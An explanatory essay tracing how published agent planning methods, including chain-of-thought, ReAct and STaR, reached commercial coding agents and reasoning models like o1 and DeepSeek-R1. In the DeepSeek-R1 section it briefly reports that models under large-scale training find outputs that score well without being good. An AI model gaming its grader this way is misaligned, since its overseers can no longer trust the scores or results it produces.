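# How Published Agent Planning Methods Reached Commercial AI Agents

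## What are agent planning methods, and how can they enter a product?

Agent planning methods are published techniques for helping a language model complete a task that takes many steps. They include splitting the task up, choosing the next action, checking the result and trying a different approach after a failure. Researchers at universities and companies published the best-known methods between 2022 and 2024. AI companies now sell agents that do multi-step work, especially in software development, and these products do many of the things proposed in the papers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can draw up a plan, run a program, read the error message and try again. The papers' influence on these products is much harder to establish, and it differs from method to method.

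### From model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as whole numbers. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that software converts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. The weights stay the same while people use the model, and nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the next prompt includes it.

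A model on its own can therefore only write text, so writing "run the tests" doesn't run them. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, does everything else. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the software around an agent that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Even a chatbot has a simple scaffold, which stores the conversation, sends it back to the model with every new message and displays the reply.

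An agent's scaffold also sends the model a list of tools along with the user's request, giving each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model can then answer with a tool call, a structured request such as "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model replies without a tool call. At a conference, an Anthropic employee defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

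Some engineers use "agent" more strictly. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, a developer fixes the order of the steps in code and the model carries them out, whereas in an agent the model's output determines what happens next. Some planning methods put much of the control into code, while Claude Code and Codex leave most of it to the model.

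### A failing test, with and without the loop

Suppose a program needs a small repair. Its tests (short programs that check whether the main one behaves correctly) are failing because auth.ts, the file that handles logins, measures session length in seconds, while the tests supply milliseconds.

A user pastes auth.ts into a plain chatbot and asks for a fix. The model receives the code but not the tests, and can't run either. It writes the most plausible correction, which may be right. The user copies it into the file, runs the tests and, if they fail, pastes the error back into the chat. This is already a loop, with the user passing information between the model and the tests.

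Anthropic uses nearly the same job in its documentation for developers who build on Claude Code. With the scaffold doing the carrying, the repair takes four passes:

1. The model calls a tool that runs commands and asks for the test suite. The scaffold runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures.
2. The model calls a reading tool on auth.ts and on the file of tests. Both texts are now in the prompt, and so, in the supposed case, are the milliseconds.
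3. The model calls an editing tool to change auth.ts, then runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. The model writes a short closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

The same model could have produced both the chatbot's guess and the agent's repair, but the agent had better evidence. It read the tests before making its edit, and it had a result to check the edit against. A developer can cap the number of passes, and a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit.

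The model keeps nothing between requests, so Codex sends the whole history each time. If every pass adds about *k* tokens, *n* passes send *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk*, or roughly *kn*²/2. A hundred passes of 1,000 tokens each therefore send about five million tokens. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse the computation they did for that part. The computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in line with the length of the conversation. The history must still fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request. When a session nears this limit, Codex and Claude Code both replace the older history with a condensed version, which can lose details.

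### The methods and the products

Researchers have proposed a great many ways to improve on the bare loop, or on the single answer. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, names more than thirty in a short history of the field. Six families account for most of the ideas that people now see in commercial agents:

- Chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.
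- ReAct, also from 2022, alternates reasoning with actions, so that the result of one action can shape the next thought.
- Reflexion, from 2023, turns a failed attempt into a written lesson for the next attempt.
- Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones.
- Skill libraries, best known from the 2023 Minecraft agent Voyager, store procedures that worked so that the agent can use them again.
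- Role-playing teams such as CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, all from 2023, give separate model-driven agents different parts to play and have them work through a task by exchanging messages.

Software developers are the heaviest users of commercial agents, and a survey of them gives a fair idea of which products matter. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on answers from more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly. About 39% used Claude Code, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex, 12% Cursor, 7% the open-source OpenCode and 6% Google's Antigravity. JetBrains sells coding tools that compete with these products, but it puts their use at only around 9%.

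Such lists go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Codex was at 3%. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* that Google had ended Jules after less than two years, while still promoting Antigravity.

Chatbots now also include agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, which uses Codex technology to produce spreadsheets, slides and documents from a user's files and apps. In September, Anthropic (2026) began making everything in Claude Cowork, its agent for similar tasks, available from any Claude conversation. Users of these apps may not know, or need to know, whether a reply took one request to the model or fifty.

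### Four ways in

Suppose a company reads about a method and wants to use it in its agent. In this simple example, the method is a single rule: the agent must rerun the tests after every edit and must not finish while any test fails. The company can put this rule in four places.

The easiest way to add a planning method to a product is to put a sentence in the standing instructions that the scaffold sends with the user's request. Codex comes with instruction files written for particular models, so OpenAI can revise this text without retraining a model. A model will usually follow such an instruction, but it isn't forced to.

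Scaffold code is stricter because its rules hold whatever the model writes. For example, a programmer can make the scaffold run the tests after each edit and send the model back to work whenever one fails. *Building effective agents* describes more elaborate arrangements that developers can build this way. In one, a first request to a model produces a draft, a second produces criticism of it, and the cycle repeats. In another, now commonly called an orchestrator with subagents, a central model splits up a task and delegates the parts to other models.

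The company can also train the rule into the model by changing its weights. In training by examples, engineers collect transcripts of the behaviour they want, in this case sessions in which an agent reruns the tests after every edit. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each successive token of those transcripts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks without transcripts to copy, a grader scores each attempt (for example, 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't), and the algorithm makes the kind of output that led to high scores more probable. If attempts that include a rerun score better on average, the model will tend to rerun the tests more often, even if nobody asked for that behaviour. The two methods can also be combined. Macedo mentions work in which researchers trained an agent on its own successful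 runs.

The last place is a feature that users configure. The company provides the feature, and the user supplies the method. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several such features, including a file of standing project instructions called CLAUDE.md, subagents for delegated work, and skills, which are stored instructions that load when a task calls for them. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to write their manual checks into a skill file so that Claude can do more of the checking itself. A developer who does this for the login program adds the test rule to one project, but not to the product that Anthropic's other customers use. The effect of these features therefore depends on how many people configure them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage from June 2026, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that 26.6% of users used skills.

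In practice the four routes overlap. Codex has a tool called update_plan that the model uses to record and revise a list of steps. The tool is scaffold code, its description is prompt wording, and how readily the model calls it presumably depends partly on training. A method can also move from one route to another. A company may begin with a sentence in the prompt, train the model on the resulting sessions, and later delete the sentence because the model behaves the same way without it. The agent would then still be using the method, but someone who read the prompt and the code would find no trace of it.

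### Resemblance, descent and acceleration

When people say an agent "uses Reflexion" or "is basically ReAct", they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The weakest claim is resemblance, which means that the product works as a paper describes, whether or not its makers drew on the paper. Documented descent requires evidence that the makers took the idea from that paper. Acceleration is how much earlier a capability reached users than it would have if the method had never been published, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. If an agent learned to recover from failed tests in March 2025 and would otherwise have done so in September, publication brought the capability forward by six months.

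An invented example shows how these can differ. In 2023, a university group publishes a paper on "failure notes". After each failed test, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads the note before it tries again. In 2025, a company called Larch releases a coding agent that does exactly this.

The resemblance is complete, but perhaps nobody at Larch had read the paper. One of its engineers had kept a debugging diary for years, as many programmers do, and told the agent to keep one too. The same doubt applies to real products, because much of what the papers propose is older than the papers. Even the agent loop in a product could have come from any of several sources. Macedo traces the loop to ideas that predate language models, including the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics and a scheme for self-managing computer systems that monitors, analyses, plans and executes.

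Now suppose that Larch's design document does cite the paper, and that the engineer who wrote the feature confirms taking the idea from it. Descent is then about as well documented as it ever gets, but the paper may still not have saved Larch any time. A colleague may already have had the diary version finished and scheduled for the same release. In that case, customers would have had the same feature on the same day without the paper, and the acceleration is zero.

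A paper's influence on a product can also be hidden. Two years later Larch trains its model on thousands of sessions that contain failure notes, finds that the new model recovers from errors without writing any, and removes the feature. The agent still descends from the paper but no longer resembles it. Or the engineer did read the paper, which led Larch to build the feature six months earlier than it otherwise would have, but no document records where the idea came from.

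## How can outsiders tell whether a closed product uses a published idea?

Outsiders rarely get evidence as good as Larch's design document. For real products, they have to rely on code, what companies choose to publish, and traces such as patents, citations and job changes. Most of this evidence concerns resemblance, and some documents descent, usually for one feature at a time, but none of it measures acceleration. Dates can rule out influence, since a product that shipped before a method was public can't have been influenced by its publication.

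### Reading open-source agents

Claims about open-source agents are the easiest to check because anyone can read the source code. Two studies from 2026 compared the code of many such agents.

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, kept 13 of 22 candidate agents. Each had to be built for coding and have readable public source, and he dropped near-duplicates. The 13 range from Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to research systems that few people use. Several were changing while he worked, so he studied each one at a single commit, a saved state of the code with its own identifier. After a pilot on two very different agents, Aider and OpenHands, he settled on nine dimensions, which became 12 when he separated out three sub-questions. They cover how an agent decides what to do next, how it reaches tools and files, and how it manages its history and models. For every entry he recorded what the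 code does, how he classified it, and the file and line that support the classification. He worked alone and ran no performance tests. He used language models to navigate the code and checked their output against the source.

Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source. This is a large gap, since JetBrains found more developers using Claude Code than any other agent. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) were able to include it in *Harness Engineering* by using a copy of the source that had become public by accident. They compared 11 systems (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral's Vibe and seven open-source projects) on seven dimensions: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, coordination of several agents, and extensions. For ten of the systems, they used releases from around July 2026. They had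 also studied eight of the 11 in April, and three of their observations from then needed substantial revision by July. They warn that counts of tools and features go out of date within weeks.

Code can provide strong evidence that an agent resembles a published method, but more is needed to show that its developers got the idea from the paper. Researchers' labels can obscure this difference. Rombaut, for example, calls Reflexion "foundational" to the cycle in which an agent writes code, tests it and repairs it. He shows that agents have such a cycle, but not that their developers took it from Reflexion. Programmers were repairing code after failed tests long before Reflexion appeared in 2023.

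Developers sometimes record where an idea came from. Barbaste and colleagues found comments in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, that credit OpenCode for its edit matching, Codex for its approvals and another agent, OpenClaw, for its orchestrator prompt. They also found that Codex uses exactly the same event names as Claude Code's hooks (points at which a user's own script can step in). This is good evidence that developers borrowed from rival products, but it doesn't show whether the ideas originally came from papers. If OpenCode's developers had taken their edit matcher from a paper, the comment in Hermes would still name only OpenCode.

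Source code also doesn't show how the model was trained, and it sometimes omits the prompts. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July, OpenAI was delivering Codex's instructions for particular models from its servers, so the public repository may no longer contain them all. An open agent can also have a closed successor. For example, Google has moved consumers from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI, whose source it doesn't publish.

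### The Claude Code source

On March 31, 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on npm, a public site where developers share software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the code computers run to the code programmers wrote. Within hours, people had copied everything to other public sites. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the size at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error. It had made a similar mistake with an early version in February 2025.

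The leak let outsiders check whether the scaffold of one release resembled published methods. It didn't include the model's weights, so it can't show what Anthropic had trained Claude to do. A released package also doesn't normally include the history of changes or the discussions in which an engineer might have mentioned a paper, so it's poor evidence about whether the design came from one.

Barbaste and colleagues call their Claude Code analysis the weakest part of their study for reproducibility, because they relied on a circulated copy from March and Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206 by July. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) treats Claude Code's engine as closed and checks its behaviour against Anthropic's documentation as of July. That documentation is current and official, but it covers only what Anthropic chooses to explain.

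The leak also made it harder to tell why later agents resemble Claude Code. Within days, developers rebuilt Claude Code's architecture in a project called Claw Code, which drew about 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. If an agent released after March 2026 works like Claude Code, its makers may have read the same papers as Anthropic's engineers, or they may have read the leaked code.

### What developers write about their own agents

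A product's debt to a published idea is easy to recognise when the developer documents it. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) describes Ark, a small agent that he built for teaching and research. He writes that his goal in the first commits was to follow ReAct, and that he also relied on an OpenAI article about Codex and an Anthropic article about Claude Code. Ark's prompt tells the model to reply with a "Thought", an "Action" and an "Action Input". But Valente used Codex to write almost all of the code, so some of Ark's design may have come from patterns that Codex's model had learned. The same could happen at a company, even if none of its engineers had read the paper.

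Companies seldom give credit like this when they launch a product, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) is an exception. Plugins let ChatGPT call outside services, read web pages and run code. OpenAI describes the browsing feature as "motivated by past work" and names its own WebGPT, along with GopherCite, BlenderBot2, LaMDA2 "and others". The four named systems were language-model systems that used search results or other outside sources. This supports the claim that the idea of letting a chatbot read the web came from earlier systems. It's weaker evidence about the design, since a team can be motivated by a system and still build its own version differently. OpenAI names no such predecessors for the code interpreter or for plugins from other companies.

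ReAct isn't among the named works, although people were already discussing it in public. Six days before the launch, Willison (2023) linked to a post by Matt Webb about ReAct and LangChain, a popular library for building such loops. OpenAI acknowledged that many developers were experimenting with ideas similar to plugins. This doesn't establish that the plugins team used ReAct. The team could have read the paper months earlier or extended WebGPT without it. Outside papers are less likely to have greatly sped up the work on browsing, because OpenAI already had its own browsing model, WebGPT, which it credited.

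Engineering posts usually contain much more technical detail and less credit. Bolin explains the Codex loop step by step without naming a research paper. The text descriptions of his diagrams use the words "thought", "action" and "observation", which are ReAct's terms. These words were common among developers by January 2026, so they don't establish that the Codex team began with the paper. The missing citation is also weak evidence that the team didn't, because engineers write such posts to help other developers and needn't review the literature. A post like this is strong evidence that the product resembled the published method when the post was written.

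A company may edit a post after its publication date. Anthropic published *Building effective agents* in December 2024, but the current version recommends sending easy questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out later. Anyone using the post to show what Anthropic advised in 2024 needs a copy from that year.

Technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are often the best public evidence about training. Developers may explain how they chose examples, what they rewarded and whose method they adapted, which can document that the model's training drew on a published method. It may be reasonable to guess that a closed company trained its own model the same way, but the guess doesn't establish that the methods are similar, let alone that they share a source. Citations also need to be read in context, because developers cite papers they merely know about as well as papers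 they built on.

System cards, in which companies describe a model's abilities and safety tests, can provide evidence that a product resembles a published method. For example, a company might mention that the model delegated work to copies of itself during a test. But companies write system cards to explain risks, and may have no reason to say where a method came from.

Public documentation of agents has large gaps. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A blank entry means the researchers found no public information, so it isn't evidence that the agent lacks the feature.

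### Patents, citations and people

A patent application shows who claimed an idea and when. Google filed a US application for chain-of-thought prompting on August 5, 2022, and it was still under examination in April 2026, according to *Prompting Machine-Learned Models Using Chains of Thought*, a record on the patent-tracking site Prosecution Insights. The international version, by Austin, Luan and colleagues, lists Jason Wei, the lead author of the chain-of-thought paper, as an inventor. The application is good evidence that Google regarded the method as its invention, but it doesn't show that any Google product uses it, because companies also patent ideas they never sell. It also provides no evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic did.

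Patent applications can also become public late. *Instruction Fine-Tuning Machine-Learned Models Using Intermediate Reasoning Steps* (Chung, Zoph and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train models on worked reasoning. Google's claim to the idea dates from January 27, 2023, but the application became public only on August 1, 2024, so an outsider who dated the idea by the application's publication would place it 18 months too late.

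One of the inventors, Barret Zoph, is also listed as a contributor to OpenAI's March 2023 plugins announcement. Staff moves like this make it plausible that a company knew about a method, but they don't show that the company used it, since people work on different things in a new job. They also complicate any claim that publication sped up adoption, because a company that hires someone who already knows a method might have adopted it just as early without a published paper.

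Citation counts are easy to collect but are a poor guide to whether a product uses an idea. They mostly reflect what researchers mention in other papers, and a company can use an idea for years without citing it. A high count may also partly reflect a large company's reach if papers with Big Tech funding attract more citations, as the title of *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) indicates.

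Patent citations are closer to commercial use, but they also miss some of the ideas that companies use. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026), a study of biotechnology, notes that demand, visibility and patenting habits all affect whether a promising idea is cited in a patent. Software companies that protect their agents through secrecy may produce even fewer of these citations. A patent citation can support the claim that the patented invention drew on a published idea, but the lack of one is little evidence that it didn't.

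Interviews are the most direct way to ask whether a product's method came from a paper. They're also the only source discussed here that lets someone ask whether the paper sped up the work, for example by asking if the team had a prototype before it saw the paper. The answer would still be an engineer's opinion about what would have happened without the paper. People also forget where they got an idea, or name a famous paper because it describes well what they had already done, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from answering at all. Barbaste and colleagues think interviews with engineers at each company would be the right way to follow up their study, but they didn't do any.

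### An example: the missing frameworks

Many planning methods reached developers as software packages as well as papers. Frameworks such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI provide ready-made loops, memories and teams of agents. To use one, a developer imports it by adding a line that loads the framework's code into the program. If the makers of commercial agents had built on these frameworks, their source code should contain the imports.

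Barbaste and colleagues checked whether the 11 systems use agent frameworks. They read the files that list each system's outside packages and searched the code for imports of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, AutoGen, CrewAI and eight others. In roughly four million lines of code, they found no agent that runs on any of these frameworks, and Gemini CLI does not use Google's own framework.

Aider and OpenCode were near misses. Aider can install LlamaIndex to search its own manual, but doesn't need it to edit code. OpenCode uses a package from the company Vercel to communicate with different companies' models, which is a much narrower job than running an agent.

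This nearly rules out reuse of the frameworks' code in these 11 systems. But Barbaste and colleagues didn't trace privately modified copies or plugins that load while an agent is running, and they write that they would be "surprised, but not shocked" to learn of a hidden use. The result doesn't extend to every coding agent, since one of Rombaut's 13, a research system called Prometheus, uses LangGraph to control the order of its steps.

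The finding is much weaker evidence about ideas. In March 2023, Willison summarised in one sentence the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a thought and an action, and software carries out the action and returns an observation. A programmer who read that sentence could write the loop without importing anything. Valente's complete loop takes 18 lines. A search for imports would find nothing in such a program, even though its central idea came directly from ReAct.

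The lack of a LangChain import in Codex is weak evidence that its developers didn't use LangChain's ideas. OpenAI wrote Codex in Rust, while LangChain comes as Python and JavaScript libraries, so even an engineer who had learned everything about agents from LangChain would probably have had to rewrite the agent loop. A program might also import LangChain only to extract text from PDF files and use none of its ideas about agents.

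Anthropic's advice from December 2024 offers a practical reason for the missing imports. Anthropic suggests starting with direct calls to a model, because many patterns take only a few lines of code, and warns that frameworks can make an agent harder to debug by hiding the prompts and responses. In the same post, it also recommends several patterns, such as the orchestrator with subagents. A developer who followed all of this advice would use the ideas without importing the packages.

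Companies that avoided frameworks may not have done so because of Anthropic's post. Barbaste and colleagues write at one point that every commercial provider "has followed" its advice, but elsewhere they leave open whether companies were influenced by it or learned the same lessons from experience. Anthropic wrote that the most successful teams it had worked with already weren't using complex frameworks, which suggests that at least some teams learned this from experience before the advice was published.

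The post also shows how an idea's origin can be obscured. Anthropic tells developers to put as much care into the "agent-computer interface", the tools and instructions a model works with, as designers put into interfaces for people. The post doesn't mention SWE-agent, a university project whose researchers had introduced the term earlier in 2024. Barbaste and colleagues credit SWE-agent in their review of earlier research, but later in the same study write that the concept originated in Anthropic's post.

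## How did chain-of-thought turn from a prompt into something models are trained to do?

Chain-of-thought also has a disputed origin, but its record is much longer than that of the agent-computer interface. In 2020, people had to word a prompt carefully to get a model to reason in writing before it answered. AI companies now sell reasoning models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without such a prompt.

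### Why written steps help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, however hard the question is. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this is partly why language models were bad at long calculations. A model that answers immediately must do the whole calculation in a single pass. If it writes intermediate steps first, each token adds another pass, which takes everything written so far as input.

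*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a grocery order. The groceries cost $40, the delivery company adds a 25% fee and a $3 charge, and the customer adds a $4 tip. The largest version of Google's PaLM model first wrote that 25% of $40 is $10. That $10 then became part of its input, so it only had to add 40, 10, 3 and 4 to get the correct answer, $57. A smaller version of PaLM also got the fee right, but it left out the tip and answered $53.

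The pseudonymous writer Gwern explains the benefit with a simple probability calculation in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021). If a problem takes *n* steps, each step is right with probability *P*, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then the chance of a correct answer is *P*ⁿ. For a five-step problem, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises that chance from about 60% to about 95%. Breaking a problem into small, specific steps makes each one easier to get right. Gwern guesses that a model might have to be more than ten times larger to get the same improvement from size alone.

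Agents often need far more than five steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a hundred steps succeed only 37% of the time. But the formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, so a model that goes back and fixes its own can do much better.

Wei and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting helped simply because the model did more computation before answering, whatever it wrote. They had a model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, Google's LaMDA model solved 6.5% of the problems with ordinary prompting, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with written reasoning before the answer. It solved 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. For this model, at least, the extra text helped only when it contained reasoning and came before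 the answer.

### The same discovery, several times

OpenAI gave outsiders access to its GPT-3 model in mid-2020, and many people used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. According to Gwern, players found in July that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, but could often solve a problem when they had a character in a fictional dialogue work it out step by step. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)'* link directory includes 2020 posts from the message board 4chan, one featuring a character called Holo the Wise Wolf.

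In November 2021, Nye and colleagues, from MIT and Google, published the same idea under the name "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on chosen examples) on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out the steps learned to add, and could do some sums with nine or ten digits. Models that gave only the answer failed even at the largest size tested. Scratchpads also helped without fine-tuning. With four examples in the prompt, a large model evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad, compared with 8.8% without a scratchpad.

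Wei and colleagues, at Google, first posted their paper in January 2022. They put eight worked examples in the prompt and did no training. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, this raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9% to 56.9% and GPT-3's from 15.6% to 46.9%. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for such problems and paired with a second model that scored its answers. Small models didn't benefit, and the smallest PaLM's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

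In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues left out the worked examples and added only the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). This raised the GSM8K score of one version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model scored 48.7% with the eight worked examples, so most of the gain didn't depend on showing it how to reason.

It's well documented that chain-of-thought prompting drew on scratchpads. Wei and colleagues cite the scratchpad paper and thank four of its authors for discussions, and a fifth, Maarten Bosma, co-wrote both papers. There's no similar evidence that the researchers learned from the players, whom Wei and colleagues don't cite. Gwern describes the academic versions as rediscoveries.

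The journalist Alex Reisner goes further in an April 2026 *Atlantic* article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, which he summarises as showing that the industry is "just copying a trick" from 2020. The dates support the players' claim to have used the prompt first, but they don't show that anyone at Google or OpenAI got the idea from the players. The players also couldn't train GPT-3, and much of what reasoning models can do comes from training.

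In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak observes that the chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so a released model had been much more capable than people thought. But anyone who had read the players' 2020 posts could have known about this ability after about two months.

### Training on reasoning that worked

Training models on written reasoning is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues cite Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to explain its answers to algebra problems, and Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on written GSM8K solutions in 2021. This training required people to write many good solutions, and Wei and colleagues presented prompting as a way to avoid that work.

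Zelikman, Wu and Goodman found another way around it in March 2022 with STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their method has the model write its own training examples:

1. Give the model a few worked examples, and have it write reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set with known answers.
2. Keep the attempts that end in the correct answer. Where the model failed, show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there, and keep that too if it works.
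3. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
4. Repeat with the new model, which should solve more problems and so supply more examples.

The first step is a chain-of-thought prompt, which directly produces the training data. There is also a personal connection, since Wei and colleagues thank Wu for discussions.

STaR's weak point is that its filter checks only the final answer. Wei and colleagues describe a problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the model must work out how many remain. LaMDA calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting. STaR would train on this attempt because the answer is correct. Faulty reasoning rarely led to correct answers by luck on GSM8K (one or two of the 50 correct answers examined, as the paper's main text and appendix give different counts).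 Wei and colleagues found this much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where a guess has a fair chance of being right.

Process supervision deals with this by grading every step. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with grading final answers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then applied it on a larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the labels. Such a model should mark down the last step of the penguin solution. The researchers solved 78% of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, by using the second model to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. They didn't use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, but other researchers could see how to do so.

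According to Gwern, training models on model-generated reasoning was standard by 2023. Google's January 2023 patent application on training with worked reasoning fits this account.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The accompanying post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explains that o1 writes a chain of thought before it answers, and that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve those chains. OpenAI writes that the model learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break down hard steps and try a different approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

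OpenAI's post on o1 omits most of the details needed to trace the method. It doesn't say whether the grader scored individual steps or only final answers, or what reasoning examples the model had learned from beforehand. OpenAI also showed users summaries of o1's chains of thought instead of the raw text.

OpenAI's o1 is still well documented as a descendant of chain-of-thought in general, because the company uses the term and employed several of the people who had developed the idea. Its list of o1's contributors includes Jason Wei, who had moved from Google; Hyung Won Chung, an inventor on the Google patent application; and Cobbe and Lightman. Any claim that o1 used STaR's loop or process supervision is an inference. Both methods were public and would have suited the job, and Lightman knew process supervision well, but he may have worked on something else by then, or tried it and dropped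 it.

The o1 researchers put more weight on internal experiments in their recollections. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown used Sudoku to explain why longer thinking should help, because a solution can take a long time to find but is easy to recognise. Another o1 researcher told Sequoia that conviction came when the trends in the data began to line up. These accounts are evidence of why OpenAI persisted with the approach, but they don't establish where it came from.

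OpenAI had also been working on mathematical reasoning for years. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that a team called MathGen, on which Lightman worked, had been instrumental in developing OpenAI's reasoning models. Alexander Wei (not Jason Wei) told Scientific American that he was on the same team when he helped prepare a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's own work, including GSM8K in 2021 and process supervision in 2023, could plausibly have led to o1 without Google's prompting paper, although people dispute how much that paper sped things up.

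### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed far more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a reasoning model, beginning with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They took a model that had learned only to continue text and applied reinforcement learning without first giving it reasoning to imitate. In a short template, they told it to reason before answering and to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. This template is a simple chain-of-thought prompt, and the paper cites Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues as background.

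DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and, with equal weight, for using the tags. A program checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran competition code against tests, but the reasoning was not graded. DeepSeek chose not to use a trained model to grade either steps or answers, because models in large-scale training tend to find outputs that score well without being good. It also tried tree search, without success.

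For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, and *Aᵢ*, its advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and four are correct. Without the format reward, which is the same for every attempt, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the algorithm doesn't favor any of them.

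This training signal is crude because the algorithm encourages everything in a correct attempt, including any useless steps. But DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Over that many attempts, habits that make a correct answer more likely should be reinforced more than habits that don't.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew longer, and it reconsidered earlier steps more often. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it did so. DeepSeek is mostly right to present the longer reasoning as having developed without outside adjustment, but one jump in both length and accuracy came at step 8,200, when its researchers doubled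 the maximum response length.

It's less clear how much of this reasoning was new to the model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues examined other models trained in a similar way. The trained models did better than the original models when given only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both had a large number of attempts. For those models, training seems mainly to have made good reasoning more likely. Some of that reasoning presumably came from worked solutions in the original models' training text, so published chains of thought could have influenced a reasoning model through its data.

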